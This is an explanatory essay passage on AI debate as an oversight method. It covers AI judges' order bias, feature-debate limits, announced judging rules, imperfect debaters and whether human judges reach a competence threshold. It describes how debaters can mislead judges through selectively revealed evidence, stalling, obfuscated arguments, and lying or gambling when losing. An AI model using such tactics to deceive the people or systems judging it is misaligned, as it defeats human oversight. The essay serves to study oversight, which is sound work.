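*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment that presented the same debates to AI judges in two orders. Under one set of standing instructions, judges running on the model Gemma started at 77.0% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. Judges running on Qwen and Llama showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In another condition, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%, but its average confidence stayed at about 94 out of 100.

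### A judge who sees only part of the evidence

A judge can also reach the wrong answer without making any mistake in reasoning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalises the digit game into feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the question concerns some function of them. The debaters, who know every feature, state their answers and then take turns truthfully revealing N features each. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, updates them on the revealed features, and estimates the answer. A debater scores well if its answer is closer to this estimate than the opponent's.

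If the answer depends on at most N features, optimal debaters give the right answer, because either could reveal all of those features. If it depends on even one more, the answer they give can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a plan is safe if and only if ten conditions hold, and the judge treats each as an independent coin toss. In fact they all hold. With four turns, Alice can show that four of them do, while Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is left with six unknown conditions and puts the probability that the plan is safe at 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%. Both debaters do best by giving that answer, although the plan is safe.

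Other questions make the judge change sides repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 20 features have the value 1, and the judge thinks each has only a 0.1% chance of being 1. If all 20 are 1, every feature the debaters reveal reverses the judge's opinion, and each time the judge is about 98% sure. A debater can also stall by raising a real problem that has a solution, which the opponent must then use a turn to present.

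Debates about pros and cons do better, but short ones can still mislead the judge. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has three independent arguments that each multiply the odds in her favour by 4, and Bob has ten that each halve them. All 13 arguments together give odds of 64 to 1,024, so Alice is right with a probability of only 5.9%. But if each debater has three turns, the judge arrives at odds of 64 to 8 and is 89% sure of Alice's side. The judge treats the arguments as if they turned up by chance, although each debater picked its strongest.

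A judge who knows there are 13 arguments, and that debaters start with their best, can at least notice the danger. Bob's last argument halved the odds, so the seven unheard arguments could each halve them again, taking them from 8 to 1 in Alice's favour to 16 to 1 against her.

Multiplying odds this way is valid only for independent arguments. Ten studies that reuse the same data shouldn't count ten times. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may fail on questions without clear standards of success because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

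Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. In their model, the worst error is at least half the difference between the judge's final estimates in the two orders, so a large difference implies a large worst error. The Gemma judges failed this check badly, though they favoured the first speaker and feature debate favours the last. Passing the check is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, since in the example with ten conditions the judge's estimate is 1.6% in either order.

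Short debates can be accurate if later features matter less. In one version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about a thousandth of the largest difference the features could make.

Feature debate leaves out claims about the whole picture, which Kovařík and Carey think are critical to the success of real debates. Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice points to the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot, so Bob has to defend a second lie that fits his first. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they ran no formal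 experiment.

### Announcing the rule in advance

Judges who see limited evidence can do better if their rule for choosing the winner accounts for how debaters select that evidence. Alexander Heckett and Vincent Conitzer study such rules in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or hurt productivity. Two economists on opposite sides each submit four historical cases. One has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician sees only the submitted cases and can't tell which economist had more.

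The politician can announce beforehand that cases from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify, so the rule measures how much choice each economist had.

An economist with 32 cases can pick four in 35,960 ways, while one with 8 cases has only 70 ways. Suppose the politician ranks all possible submissions at random, publishes the ranking, and lets the higher-ranked submission win. The economist with fewer cases then wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If the economists know each other's cases, a more elaborate random rule picks the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

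These figures depend on optimal play against a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. They also assume that the side with more cases is right and that the politician verifies all eight submitted cases without error. In general, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. In a debate with several turns, a rule also can't depend on replies that the judge never sees.

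### Debaters who are nearly perfect

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no real system will play optimally. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't mislead the judge on purpose, and they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

Even rare mistakes can make the verdict of a long debate unreliable. Suppose Alice is right, has only one winning choice at each of her 50 turns, and finds it 99% of the time. Against a perfect Bob, she wins 0.99⁵⁰ of her debates, or about 60%. An imperfect Bob would let her recover from some of her mistakes, so the outcome depends on how well matched they are. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments make this problem worse, because the honest debater may have no practical way to find the winning choice.

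Missing one of Bob's objections may hurt Alice more than missing a good argument of her own. A simulation by Lim and Lee suggests why. They generated a million random game trees for each setting, with five moves at every position, and made a program ignore three of the five on one player's turns. When the program ignored some of its own moves, it rarely chose one of the two worst moves available. When it ignored some of its opponent's, it chose one of them much more often, because a bad move looks good if the program overlooks the reply that refutes it.

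A debater who is losing also has reason to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but gives them some chance of winning. A losing debater could similarly search for subtle points that might prove important, or could lie. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a simple win, so that debaters would no longer benefit from gambles that lower their average score.

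Debaters also have to find good moves among an enormous number of possible sentences. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who can look up the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. In general this isn't enough to learn efficiently. But if the lookup also includes some random noise, a player's average shortfall against the best fixed move falls roughly as √(ln N / T) after T games with N possible moves. For moves of 1,000 bits, reaching a 5% shortfall takes about 280,000 games, ignoring constants. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, but it assumes that someone can supply the best response each time.

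### Is there a threshold for judges?

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They say the competence of human judges is an empirical question. But they write that the PSPACE argument points to a threshold of judging ability, above which only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do in practice.

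The theorem implies that a judge who can evaluate a Boolean formula without mistakes can settle every problem in PSPACE, since debaters can translate each one into the formula game. With cross-examination, the judge only has to check a single gate. The skill the judge needs grows only with the length of what they must read, not with the difficulty of the question.

However, if ability means the share of leaves a judge gets right, the theorem gives no threshold below 100%. The judge who overlooked one "not" was right at seven out of eight leaves, but an optimal Alice still won every debate about the false formula. As debates get longer, one predictable mistake can affect an ever smaller share of the leaves and still decide the result.

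Majority voting can make unpredictable mistakes rare if the judge is right more than half the time at every leaf. If a judge is right 70% of the time at every leaf, independently on each attempt, the majority of 25 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. A high average accuracy is not enough, because the debaters could steer towards the leaves where the judge is not that reliable. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes among several people as one remedy for biased judging, along with selecting or training better judges, but such a vote does not correct a mistake that most people share.

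The theorem also assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem, but a human judge already has beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, then to refute it Bob may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues raise this difficulty, which the theorem can't resolve because its judge has no beliefs that conflict with the rules of the game.

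People may also appear to be above the threshold for reasons that won't last. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to help people check AI models' output. It found that the people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a person who can judge today's debaters may not be able to judge stronger ones.
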